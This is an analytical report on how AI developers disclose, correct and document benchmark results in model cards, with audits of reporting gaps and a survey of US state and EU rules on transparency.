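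The second correction is more serious but gives readers less information. ARC-AGI-1 is a test of abstract visual puzzles with public and semi-private portions. Anthropic stated in its card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had trained the model only on the public training set, and it published a chart of scores on the public test set. In November 2025 it disclosed that it had trained on a reshuffled mix of the public training and test sets. The first chart may therefore have shown scores on puzzles from the model's training data. Anthropic replaced it with semi-private scores from the ARC Foundation, which runs the benchmark. The log explains the error clearly but doesn't give the old and new scores, so readers need an earlier copy of the card to see how much the scores changed.

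### OpenAI's changing advice on coding benchmarks

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and developers soon made it a standard part of their launch announcements. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI explained why it had stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro until better tests were available. It then audited Pro, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and retracted the recommendation. The retraction probably dates from May 2026 or later, because Pro came out in September 2025 and OpenAI describes eight months of progress on its public tasks in the audit.

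OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an audit that weakened the case for its own advice, but the advice was weak from the start. In February it reported checking Pro for memorised answers but not for faulty tests. Both benchmarks take their tasks and tests from the histories of software projects, so Pro was likely to share some of the other benchmark's faults. OpenAI could have warned developers that it had not yet audited Pro's tests.

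The February post still has the line "We recommend SWE-bench Pro" under its title, with no mention of the retraction. A developer that finds only that post would adopt a benchmark that OpenAI no longer recommends. A dated, one-sentence retraction notice at the top would prevent this.

The Sonnet 4.6 card has a similar gap. Anthropic revised it eleven days after OpenAI's February announcement, but the log for that revision covers only BrowseComp and a formatting fix. A buyer who still relies on the card's coding scores would need to be told that:

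- The 79.6% and 80.0% remain the recorded results, and Anthropic has not recalculated them.
- OpenAI has since found faults in 82 of the 500 tasks, and evidence that models from three developers had seen some of the answers.
- The 0.4-point gap between the two models amounts to two tasks, which is too few to favour either.
- Scores on SWE-Bench Pro don't settle the matter, because OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of that benchmark too.
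- OpenAI did not name a replacement when it withdrew the recommendation, so the buyer will need other evidence, such as a trial on their own code.

If OpenAI criticises a benchmark, Anthropic can add a note to its card that attributes the finding to OpenAI and states whether Anthropic agrees. Anthropic might reasonably object that a rival shouldn't be able to force notes into its cards this way, but buyers mainly need to know that the criticism exists.

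### Change logs, addenda and silent edits

Anthropic puts a dated change log near the front of its cards, often with the old and new wording. Some entries change how to read a score without changing the score. In the Claude Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic replaced "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget". In the Claude Fable 5 card, Anthropic (2026) corrected figures in three sections that had labelled Fable's results as Mythos's. It also corrected the effort level listed for Fable 5's best result on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, from maximum to high, so a buyer who had copied the original setting would have used more effort than necessary to match that result.

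OpenAI records changes to its cards in several ways. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a dated change log, which summarises a revision of the alignment section instead of quoting the old text. The GPT-5.5 card has one sentence about an update made the day after publication. For larger changes, OpenAI tends to publish a separate document, such as the *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which covers a whole new model family, GPT-5.2. These addenda preserve the original card, but readers have to find them all. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists two updates for GPT-6 Luna from October 2026 alone. Anthropic has also published an addendum to the Claude 4 card, for Claude Opus 4.1.

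Silent edits leave readers with the least information. Kahn (2025) reports in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* that OpenAI called GPT-4.5 "not a frontier model" in its February 2025 paper on the model, then deleted the line within hours for unclear reasons.

In September 2026 OpenAI published its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, took it down, and put it back up with different benchmark scores. Fortune (2026) reported that the changes seemed to favour Astra. Some edits worked against Astra, including increases to two scores for Anthropic models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI first blamed a bug in its publishing software and then an internet outage. It later said it couldn't disclose the reason, but that the reason had nothing to do with the scores.

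OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the snapshot, scaffold and run. That explains why two runs can give different scores, but not why the company replaced one set with another. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy used the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. The public evidence doesn't establish that OpenAI did this. The company may have posted an old table by mistake. A log entry with the old scores, the new ones and the reason for each change would have let readers judge.

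Outside monitors can catch some unannounced edits, but they also make mistakes. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded a change to the GPT-5.5 card on 4 September 2026. A month later it found that its software had mistaken page elements, such as navigation links, for part of the card. Its *Artifact of a Superseded Extractor* (2026) withdrew the record under a permanent correction number, with both dates and an explanation of the error. Few AI developers document their own corrections this thoroughly.

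### What a change log should record

The right-hand column below applies a fuller specification to Anthropic's correction of the one-agent BrowseComp score for Opus 4.6:

| Field | What the developer should record | Anthropic's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent identifier | A number that never changes or passes to another entry | None |
| Date | The day the correction appeared | 6 March 2026 |
| Claim affected | The exact score or sentence, and where it appears | Highest one-agent BrowseComp score, in two named figures |
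| Old and new value | Both, in full | 83.97% and 83.73% |
| Cause | What went wrong, and whether the developer reran the test | The first detector missed three answers; no rerun |
| Who found it | The developer, an outside tester or a user | Anthropic's improved detector |
| Effect on conclusions | Whether any ranking, safety judgement or release decision changed | Not stated |
| Earlier copies | A link to every previous version | No links in the log |

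The current Opus 4.6 card gives readers no way to find its earlier versions. Anthropic could easily fix this, because two of them are still online at their own addresses. One includes revisions only up to 10 February, and the other, apparently the first version, has no revision log.

Describing the effect on conclusions takes more judgement, but most buyers would read this field first. The Opus 4.5 log lists the false statement about training data above entries such as a repeated "of". Developers could put changes to scores, settings and conclusions in one list and spelling fixes in another. They should also check where else a corrected number appears. For example, the Sonnet 4.6 card compares that model with Opus 4.6, but it is unclear from its log whether Anthropic updated any Opus scores there.

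### Records that software can read

Correcting a PDF doesn't update the leaderboards, articles and competitors' model cards that copied the old number. Machine-readable records can help because they store each result in labelled fields that software can search and compare. At present, results are scattered across papers, blog posts and test logs in incompatible formats. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a common format and a public repository for machine-readable records.

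The EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever* documentation includes a sample record for Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The record's identifier combines the benchmark collection's name, the model's name and the retrieval time, so a later copy gets a new identifier and doesn't overwrite the first. Another field shows whether the result came from a published document or directly from a test run. The `evaluator_relationship` field is "third_party" because Hugging Face ran the test. The retrieval time, in November 2025, is when someone collected the result, so the record still needs a separate date for the test run.

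The `generation_config` section holds the settings used to produce the answers, such as the temperature, and has a space for details that don't fit elsewhere. A companion file can hold the result for each question. If Anthropic had published one for BrowseComp, anyone could have removed the flagged answers and recalculated the score. After OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a leaderboard could have automatically attached a warning to every score on the public split.

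The format can't ensure that developers report their settings accurately, and one field may make results look more independent than they are. In the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, a reviewer asks why `evaluator_relationship` covers only the evaluator's link to the model and not its link to the benchmark. By that definition, Epoch AI's run of o3 on FrontierMath is a third-party result, even though OpenAI paid for the benchmark. Another comment suggests naming the model's developer, the benchmark's creator and the evaluator separately, so that software can work out the relationships. But people type names inconsistently, a problem that standard identifiers for organisations would largely solve.

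### Citing a card that changes

Frequent revision could make a card impossible to cite reliably. If a researcher quotes a score of 83.97% and a reader later finds 83.73% in the card, the researcher seems to have made a mistake. Contracts and safety assessments also have to refer to a text that stays fixed.

If a model card has numbered versions, a researcher can cite version 2, and a reader can open that version and find a notice linking to the correction. The EvalEval Coalition's guide *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* describes the same rule for the coalition's own database. The coalition publishes dated snapshots and makes corrections only in later ones. For the same reason, the guide recommends that developers keep their source documents stable and clearly dated.

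The objection does apply to cards that developers edit in place. OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini is dated 1 March 2024, nine months before OpenAI announced o3. In April 2026, OpenAI added a section that includes a statement that it assessed GPT-5.2 Thinking. Someone who cited the card by its printed date would attribute 2026 test results to a 2024 document.

Maintaining old cards also takes staff time, and developers release new models every few months. A developer could reasonably stop logging corrections once it no longer sells the model or uses its scores in comparisons. After that, the card could stay online with a notice that the system is no longer in production and a link to the current card, as the o3 card does.

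## What published cards disclose and omit

Three audits have measured how much of this information developers publish. One counted empty fields in a database of results from across the industry, another checked three developers' reports against a list of criteria, and the third scored whole companies. All three found large gaps, but some of their headline figures make the cards look less complete than they are.

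### Empty fields in a database of 102,000 results

For the *Evaluation Cards* audit, Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The results came from the logs of common testing programs, public leaderboards and volunteers. For each combination of model, benchmark and metric, the researchers checked whether their database held the basic settings needed to rerun the test. For most benchmarks, these were only the temperature and the maximum number of tokens. For agent benchmarks, they also included the scaffold, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

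Of 50,461 combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one of the fields checked. The temperature was missing from 93.9% and the token limit from 95.6%, and no agent result had an evaluation plan or limits. Even a record with every field could be impossible to reproduce, because the list leaves out the hardware and the random seed.

Developers seemed to document their results less fully than outside testers did. For 180 pairs of models and benchmarks that both had reported, the developers' entries had 0.0% of the basic fields filled in, compared with 16.6% for the outsiders' entries. Reuel and colleagues conclude that the gap is more severe when developers report their own results. That is true of the database, but a blank field can mean either that the developer never stated the setting or that nobody copied it from a PDF into the database. Outside testers often use standard software that records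 settings automatically, which probably explains part of the difference.

According to Digital Applied, page 253 of Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 specifies the effort level, the number of trials and "default sampling". "Default sampling" tells a reader something about temperature but gives no number to enter in a database. Cards sometimes state limits too, such as the token budget that Anthropic corrected in its Opus 4.8 card. The 0.0% is therefore a poor estimate of what cards contain. One company's detailed card can't supply a better estimate, which would require looking up all 180 pairs in the developers' own documents.

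The audit's figure for benchmark documentation has a similar problem. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the recommended information, or about 3 fields out of 28. But the database had a detailed description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark almost certainly had no such description. The field for whether a benchmark is still maintained was empty for every benchmark. The project created that field and relies on developers to volunteer the answer.

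Only one organisation had reported results for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. That organisation usually seems to have been an outsider, such as a leaderboard. Results reported only by the developer were most common on agent benchmarks, at 15.1%, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Agent scores therefore get fewer outside checks, and they also depend heavily on the scaffold.

### Three safety reports against one checklist

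Reading the cards themselves avoids the problem of blank database fields. STREAM, the proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, was designed for this. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria fall into six categories:

- Threat relevance (3 criteria) covers the danger being tested, the scores that would confirm or rule it out, and an example question with an answer.
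- Test construction and grading (9) covers the number and type of questions and how people or models graded the answers.
- Elicitation (3) covers the exact model version, the active safeguards and the methods used to get the model's best performance.
- Performance (3) covers average scores, uncertainty, the number of runs and results under other conditions.
- Baselines (5) cover human experts' scores, or another comparison if human scores aren't feasible.
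- Interpretation (5) covers the conclusions, the evidence that would have changed them, forecasts, disagreements and the time allowed for review before release.

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so not every criterion applies to every test. STREAM measures how well a developer reports a test, so a badly designed test can still get full marks.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for its ProtocolQA test but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 criteria for any test, and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19.

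Taken together, the reports did better. At least one of them fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison, so for most gaps a developer could copy a competitor's example. All three reports included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory procedures:

| | OpenAI o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of report | 16 April 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 27 June 2025 |
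| Answer format | Choose the one correct option | Choose every correct option | Choose the one correct option |
| Labelled confidence intervals | No | No | Yes |
| Human experts' scores | Yes | Yes | No |
| Example question | No | No | No |
| Full elicitation details | No | No | No |

The answer format changed what the test showed about o3. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in the harder format, where they had to find every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden the improvement. OpenAI named its format but did not explain how it might affect the result. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

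Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. With those scores included, the results look like expert-level performance rather than modest progress. However, the experts took a harder format of the virology test than Gemini did, so that comparison favors the model.

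Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, and all three authors then met to settle disagreements. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment. All three had helped write STREAM, and other readers might apply it differently. The sample was small and came from companies that already disclosed more than most. The reports predate STREAM, so the results show common practice in early 2025 and can't show whether developers ignored it. Reed and colleagues have the impression that reports have become more detailed over time.

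### Why the average transparency score fell

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, seems to show the opposite trend. It gives AI companies one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose, from training data to policies on misuse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

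Much of the fall comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored. The published scores make it possible to separate the effects:

| Companies included | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 14 companies in 2024 | 58 |
| The nine that reappeared in 2025, with their 2024 scores | About 55 |
| The same nine, with their 2025 scores | 49 |
| All 13 companies in 2025, including four newcomers | 41 |

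The newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 and account for nearly half of the 17-point drop. The nine returning companies' scores fell by about 6 points.

Wan and colleagues also replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, altered 36 and kept nine. They made several stricter, partly because earlier editions had awarded points for vague statements, such as that a language model could generate text. With so few indicators unchanged, nobody can say exactly how much of the 6-point fall is due to the stricter ones.

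The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Two of the nine returning companies, Anthropic and Mistral, did not prepare their own reports, so the researchers had to search for public information. Companies that prepare a report can disclose new facts in it and tend to score higher. The scores of the other seven returning companies fell by only 1 or 2 points on average, despite the stricter questions.

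That small average combines large changes in both directions. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI lost 14. Some companies did withdraw information, such as AI21 Labs, which stopped giving the size of its training data, and OpenAI, which stopped naming its computing provider. But the headline drop from 58 to 41 is weak evidence that the industry as a whole became more secretive.

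The index's findings support the other audits on the four indicators that concern tests of a model's abilities. Twelve of the 13 companies published results. Only AI21 Labs and IBM also published the code and prompts needed to reproduce them, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI each got one point out of four, for publishing results. DeepSeek and Alibaba each got two, because they also stated which abilities they had trained for.

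These scores describe models from the first half of 2025, and Anthropic has since published the contamination screens for Mythos Preview. The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* still cites the 2025 decline, and adds that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks, such as those for fairness.

### What Anthropic's 2026 cards say about Terminal-Bench

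More recent cards can be much more informative than these audits suggest. Anthropic reported Terminal-Bench scores in two cards published less than three months apart:

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of card | 9 June 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
| Benchmark version | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Scaffold | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
| Reasoning effort | Maximum | Maximum |
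| Runs per task | Five | Ten, for Mythos 5.1 |
| Who tested the Claude models | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Where rivals' scores came from | Rivals' own publications | The public leaderboard, for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Score of the Fable model | 84.3% | 55.8% |

On version 4.0 with the same scaffold, Fable 5.1 leads Fable 5 by almost 14 points. The September card gives Fable 5 a score of 42.0% on that version, half of what it scored in June. The new tasks are evidently much harder, though the change of scaffold may also have had an effect. A reader who ignored the version number would wrongly conclude that Fable 5.1 was far worse than Fable 5.

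The June card also discloses, according to Digital Applied, that in 20.9% of the trials behind Fable 5's 84.3% score, a safeguard stopped the model and the older Opus 4.8 took over. Mythos 5, which has the same weights, scored 88.0%. If Fable 5 passed at that rate when no safeguard intervened, the pass rate in the remaining trials was only about 70%. Those tasks may be harder, or the handover itself may cause failures. Either way, a customer whose work often triggers the safeguards should expect a success rate below 84.3%.

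Some of these details disappear when other publications copy the scores. The R&D World table that lists Fable 5 just ahead of GPT-5.5 gives a scaffold only for GPT-5.5. Agentpedia identifies Fable 5's scaffold as mini-SWE-agent. A reader would need both sources to know that the two models ran in different scaffolds.

Developers' own announcements can be just as brief. The opening of *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model, gives a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 without naming the benchmark version. OpenAI probably used the second version, since it released the model in September 2026, after Epoch AI had published the corrected problems, but adding "v2" would have made this clear.

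### Why developers leave information out

Developers write cards under time pressure. Anthropic published four in twelve weeks in 2026: Fable 5 on 9 June, Sonnet 5 on 30 June, Opus 5 on 24 July and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. McCaslin and colleagues note that several internal teams and outside evaluators often share the testing, all working to a commercial deadline. Someone then has to collect and check their test settings before release.

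Time pressure explains mistakes and missing analyses well, but it explains missing settings less well, because the testing team already knows them. Reed and colleagues point out that developers could fill some gaps, such as the number of questions or the human experts' scores, just by checking the benchmark's original paper.

Competition explains other omissions. Google told the index's researchers that disclosing its computing use could help rivals work out its methods, and that details of training data could help attackers poison that data. Anthropic cited competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 indicators. These reasons are plausible for model architecture or a carefully engineered scaffold, but they hardly apply to the number of runs or the version of a public benchmark.

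Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits give developers another reason to say little about their training data. This could also affect contamination reports, because a developer that publishes the overlap between its training data and a test is admitting that it trained on the overlapping material.

Without an agreed format, the same result may have to go into a card, a regulator's form and several researchers' databases, each with different fields. Reuel and colleagues argue that asking developers to fill in another form duplicates effort, and that such forms have rarely caught on. Their software instead collects what developers have already published. This saves developers work, but it can't recover a setting that nobody wrote down, and it produced some of the misleading blanks in the audit. A common format like the one in *Every Eval Ever* would deal with both the duplicated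 work and the gaps if testing software filled it in automatically.

Customers' demands may matter more than any of these obstacles. The three highest scorers on the transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask harder questions than consumers because they take on some of the model's risks. Amazon, which the index also counts as a business seller, scored only 39, so the pattern is suggestive at best. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues think such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. If so, a buyer that refused to consider scores without a named scaffold and run count would probably do more to improve disclosure than another voluntary checklist.

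### Short cards for particular readers

More disclosure makes a card harder to read in full. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 runs to 319 pages, and in the LessWrong review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the reviewer admits to skipping various things because of the length. When the Fable 5.2 card came out in November, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that he now concentrates on what is new because he has reviewed so many system cards. Few buyers will find a note about sampling on page 253 if even regular reviewers skip material.

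The best argument for shorter cards written for a defined audience is that readers need different information. A hospital choosing a model needs to know what the test measured, how reliably the model passed and what could go wrong, while a researcher rerunning the test needs the temperature and the grading code. If one document covers everything, each has to search through the other's material. The original model cards were only one or two pages long, and a card that short is more useful to a buyer than a 300-page one they won't read.

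Brevity also makes it easier to leave out awkward facts. OpenAI publishes a numbered safety summary for GPT-6 Astra that links to the full system card. In one point, OpenAI describes the model as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no score. Readers have to open the full card to check this claim and find out how OpenAI measured the improvement and how large it was.

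A developer can publish both, as OpenAI does here, but the summary and the full record should draw on the same data. The *Evaluation Cards* website works this way. Its default view, for policymakers and other non-specialists, explains in plain language what a benchmark measures and its main caveat. The research view lists the individual settings. If a setting is missing, the research view names the field, and the default view states that the developer has not documented how it prompted the model. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 specialists. Those whose reactions they report were mostly positive, and one called the time saved "huge". They have not yet tested systematically whether the website helps readers make better decisions.

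A fuller account of each score doesn't need many pages. McCaslin and colleagues' reporting template for STREAM takes up three pages. Most of the Fable 5.1 card covers subjects other than benchmark scores, such as safety tests, and developers could shorten their cards considerably by moving some of that material into separate documents. The benchmark version, scaffold, effort setting and number of runs fit on one line, which belongs directly under the score in both the summary and the full card.

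## What laws and official guidance ask for

None of the main AI laws requires a developer to state the benchmark version, scaffold or number of runs alongside an ordinary test score. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have reporting rules for developers of the most advanced models, but these mainly cover severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Buyers comparing scores on coding or office benchmarks have to rely on advertising law, contracts and voluntary guidance, which only partly make up for the lack of a disclosure requirement.

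| Law | What the developer must produce | Who receives it | Maximum fine | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A transparency report for each new model | The public | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same report | The public | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
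| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same report, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | The public; the audit report also goes to the state | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation, plus a safety report for the most capable models | Mostly regulators and companies that build on the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; enforcement began in August 2026 for newer models |

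### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. A model trained with less is not covered, however capable it is.

The developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model or a substantially modified version. The report must give the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use, and the developer's website and contact details. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion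 in property damage, in a single incident. A model card that contains all this counts as the report.

The law requires little disclosure about outside evaluators. "Two outside organisations tested the model for cyber risks" would arguably be enough. The law doesn't explicitly require developers to disclose who the evaluators were, what access they had, who paid them or whether the developer could edit their findings. It also doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes their approach to third-party assessment, but that approach could involve very little assessment.

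SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can seek a fine, and the section on fines covers only large developers. A smaller developer of a frontier model therefore must publish but faces no fine under this law for failing to do so.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, warns that without third-party verification the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. That seems likely, since the company holds most of the records that would expose a misleading summary. The law protects employees who work on severe risks if they report a violation, so the attorney general could also learn of violations from them.

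### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. It also adopted California's revenue threshold for large developers.

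The amended text, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires almost the same transparency report as California. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules and may consider further publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could require reports on dangerous capabilities to include scaffolds and run counts, but extending such a rule to benchmarks of office work would be much harder to justify under a safety law.

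Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, copies most of the California report but requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". Of the three states' rules, this requirement is the closest to the common data formats that researchers have proposed for benchmark results, but it applies only to the summaries about catastrophic risk.

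The start date of Illinois's reporting duty isn't entirely clear. The Act takes effect in 2027, and its subsection on transparency reports gives no separate start date, but McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* interprets the duty as starting in 2028. The later date makes some sense for the risk summaries, because they describe assessments under a safety framework that the Act doesn't require until 2028.

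The audits are Illinois's main addition. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, a developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer can insist on review at its own premises and restrict copying and note-taking. The audit report must name the people involved, describe their methods and any conflicts of interest, and include the lead auditor's signature. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

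These rules resolve several of the earlier questions about independence, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor. The audit covers compliance with the Act, so an auditor could confirm that a card summarises a test of biological risk without rerunning the test. The auditor also checks compliance with the ban on misleading risk statements, which is a good reason to compare the published summary with the original records. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay until 2028 gives the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

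### The European Union's form and safety report

The EU's AI Act is binding, and its Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to comply. The Act's duties for these models took effect in August 2025. According to Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, enforcement begins in August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for those already on the market.

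Two documents under the Code resemble a model card. The first is the *Model Documentation Form*, which developers can use to record the required information. Using the form is optional, according to Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General Purpose AI Models Published*. The form has fields for the model's exact name and versions, release date, architecture, training data, computing use and energy use. Developers give some of this information to companies that build products on the model, and the rest to regulators if the EU's AI Office requests it.

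The form is stricter than many model cards about identifying the model and the document. It asks for evidence that the model is authentic, such as a cryptographic hash of its files, and for the document's version number and date. It has no field for benchmark scores, and the only benchmarked quantity it asks for is the computation needed to run the model.

The second document is the Safety and Security Model Report, for models that could pose "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm linked to the most advanced capabilities. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires it to include:

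- all evaluation results relevant to those risks, with the tasks, the scoring method and the elicitation
- comparisons across model versions and test settings, and with human scores where these apply
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the access and resources that internal and external evaluators received
- any available reports from the external evaluators, or a justification for not using any
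- for each update, a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why

This is close to what a careful reader of any benchmark score would want. The Code also calls for statistically sound, reproducible tests and measures to keep test data out of training. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, which is far longer than some outside evaluators have had. If an evaluator studies a model after release, the developer normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. That is much better than METR's arrangement for GPT-5.6 Sol.

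The EU's full report goes to the AI Office, and the public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) observes that California's reports are public, while the EU's disclosures go directly to regulators. The public can therefore read California's short reports but mostly can't read the EU's more detailed ones.

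One of the Code's exemptions also depends on benchmark scores. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it scores no higher than an already assessed model on relevant lightweight benchmarks and nothing else suggests a material increase in risk. The developer can then skip outside evaluation for that risk. If the model qualifies across all risks, the developer also need not publish a summary of its report. This gives developers a reason to prefer low scores, so the AI Office would need to check that the scores were not the result of a weak scaffold or a small token budget. The Code helps by requiring strong elicitation and a margin for measurement error.

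### One coding score under each law

Suppose a large developer trains a new model with enough computation for it to count as a frontier model, and reports in the model card that it scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified. The developer doesn't mention in the card that the score comes from the best of six snapshots and was obtained with an internal scaffold that customers can't use.

SB 53 doesn't require the developer to publish or explain the score. Its ban on misleading statements doesn't apply, because the claim is about fixing software bugs, not catastrophic risk. The same will be true under the New York and Illinois laws once they take effect, and an Illinois auditor would have no reason to look at the score. The EU form doesn't include a place to report it.

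The EU safety report could include details of the scaffold behind a coding score. The Code lists hacking ability and the ability to automate AI research among the possible sources of systemic risk, and a developer might reasonably treat a coding score as evidence of them. The developer would then have to describe the elicitation and scoring to the AI Office, which would learn about the scaffold, but the developer's customers still wouldn't.

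The state laws would apply if the developer used a score to argue that its model was safe. For example, a card might cite a low score on a hacking benchmark as evidence that the model couldn't carry out a serious cyberattack, but leave out that the scaffold ended every run after a few minutes. That is a statement about catastrophic risk, and California could seek a fine if it was materially misleading and the developer had no reasonable, good-faith basis for it. These laws are therefore better suited to catching capability scores that are too low than the inflated scores that usually mislead buyers.

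### Whether advertising law fills the gap

All three state laws leave a developer's other legal duties in place, so publishing a misleading score can still break consumer-protection or advertising law. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive commercial practices, and the Commission (FTC) expects companies to have a reasonable basis for objective claims before they make them.

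In April 2025 the FTC announced a settlement with Workado over its claim that its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found an accuracy of only 53% on general-purpose text, because the underlying model worked well only on academic writing. A buyer could face the same problem with a benchmark score that is accurate for one kind of task but a poor guide to performance on another.

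The 80% coding score would be harder for the FTC to challenge because it is a real result. The agency would have to show that customers reasonably took it to mean something untrue that affected their decision, such as that the product on sale performs at that level. A launch-page promise to "fix 80% of your bugs" would be much easier to challenge than a row in a technical table. A footnote naming the internal scaffold would probably weaken the FTC's case further, which gives developers a reason to include one.

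In the US, competitors can sue over false advertising under the federal Lanham Act. EU rules allow advertisements to compare rival products only if they objectively compare relevant, representative and verifiable features. A score from an undisclosed scaffold is hard to verify, though a court would first have to decide that the model card or launch post was advertising.

Advertising law gives developers a reason not to mislead, but it doesn't tell them which settings to publish. Any penalty tends to come after buyers have relied on a misleading claim.

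### Guidance that nobody has to follow

Official guidance covers ordinary benchmarks in much more detail than the laws do. On 30 January 2026, NIST released a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2). NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the draft as voluntary and mainly for technical staff who test AI systems, including agents. NIST also sought comments until 31 March from people who use test results, such as procurement specialists.

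The draft divides its advice into three stages. As Smith summarises it, evaluators should first write down what ability they want to measure, how they will use the result, and whether the benchmark measures that ability directly or only something related to it. They should then run the test under conditions that allow fair comparisons between models and resemble real use as far as the budget permits. In reporting, they should give confidence intervals or standard errors and limit their claims to what the benchmark covers. NIST's separate report on statistical models, AI 800-3, deals with uncertainty in more depth.

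A developer that followed the advice in AI 800-2 would have to explain why a score on SWE-bench Verified supports a claim about software engineering in general, and model cards rarely explain this. But AI 800-2 was apparently still a draft in July 2026, since an international guide published that month links to the initial version.

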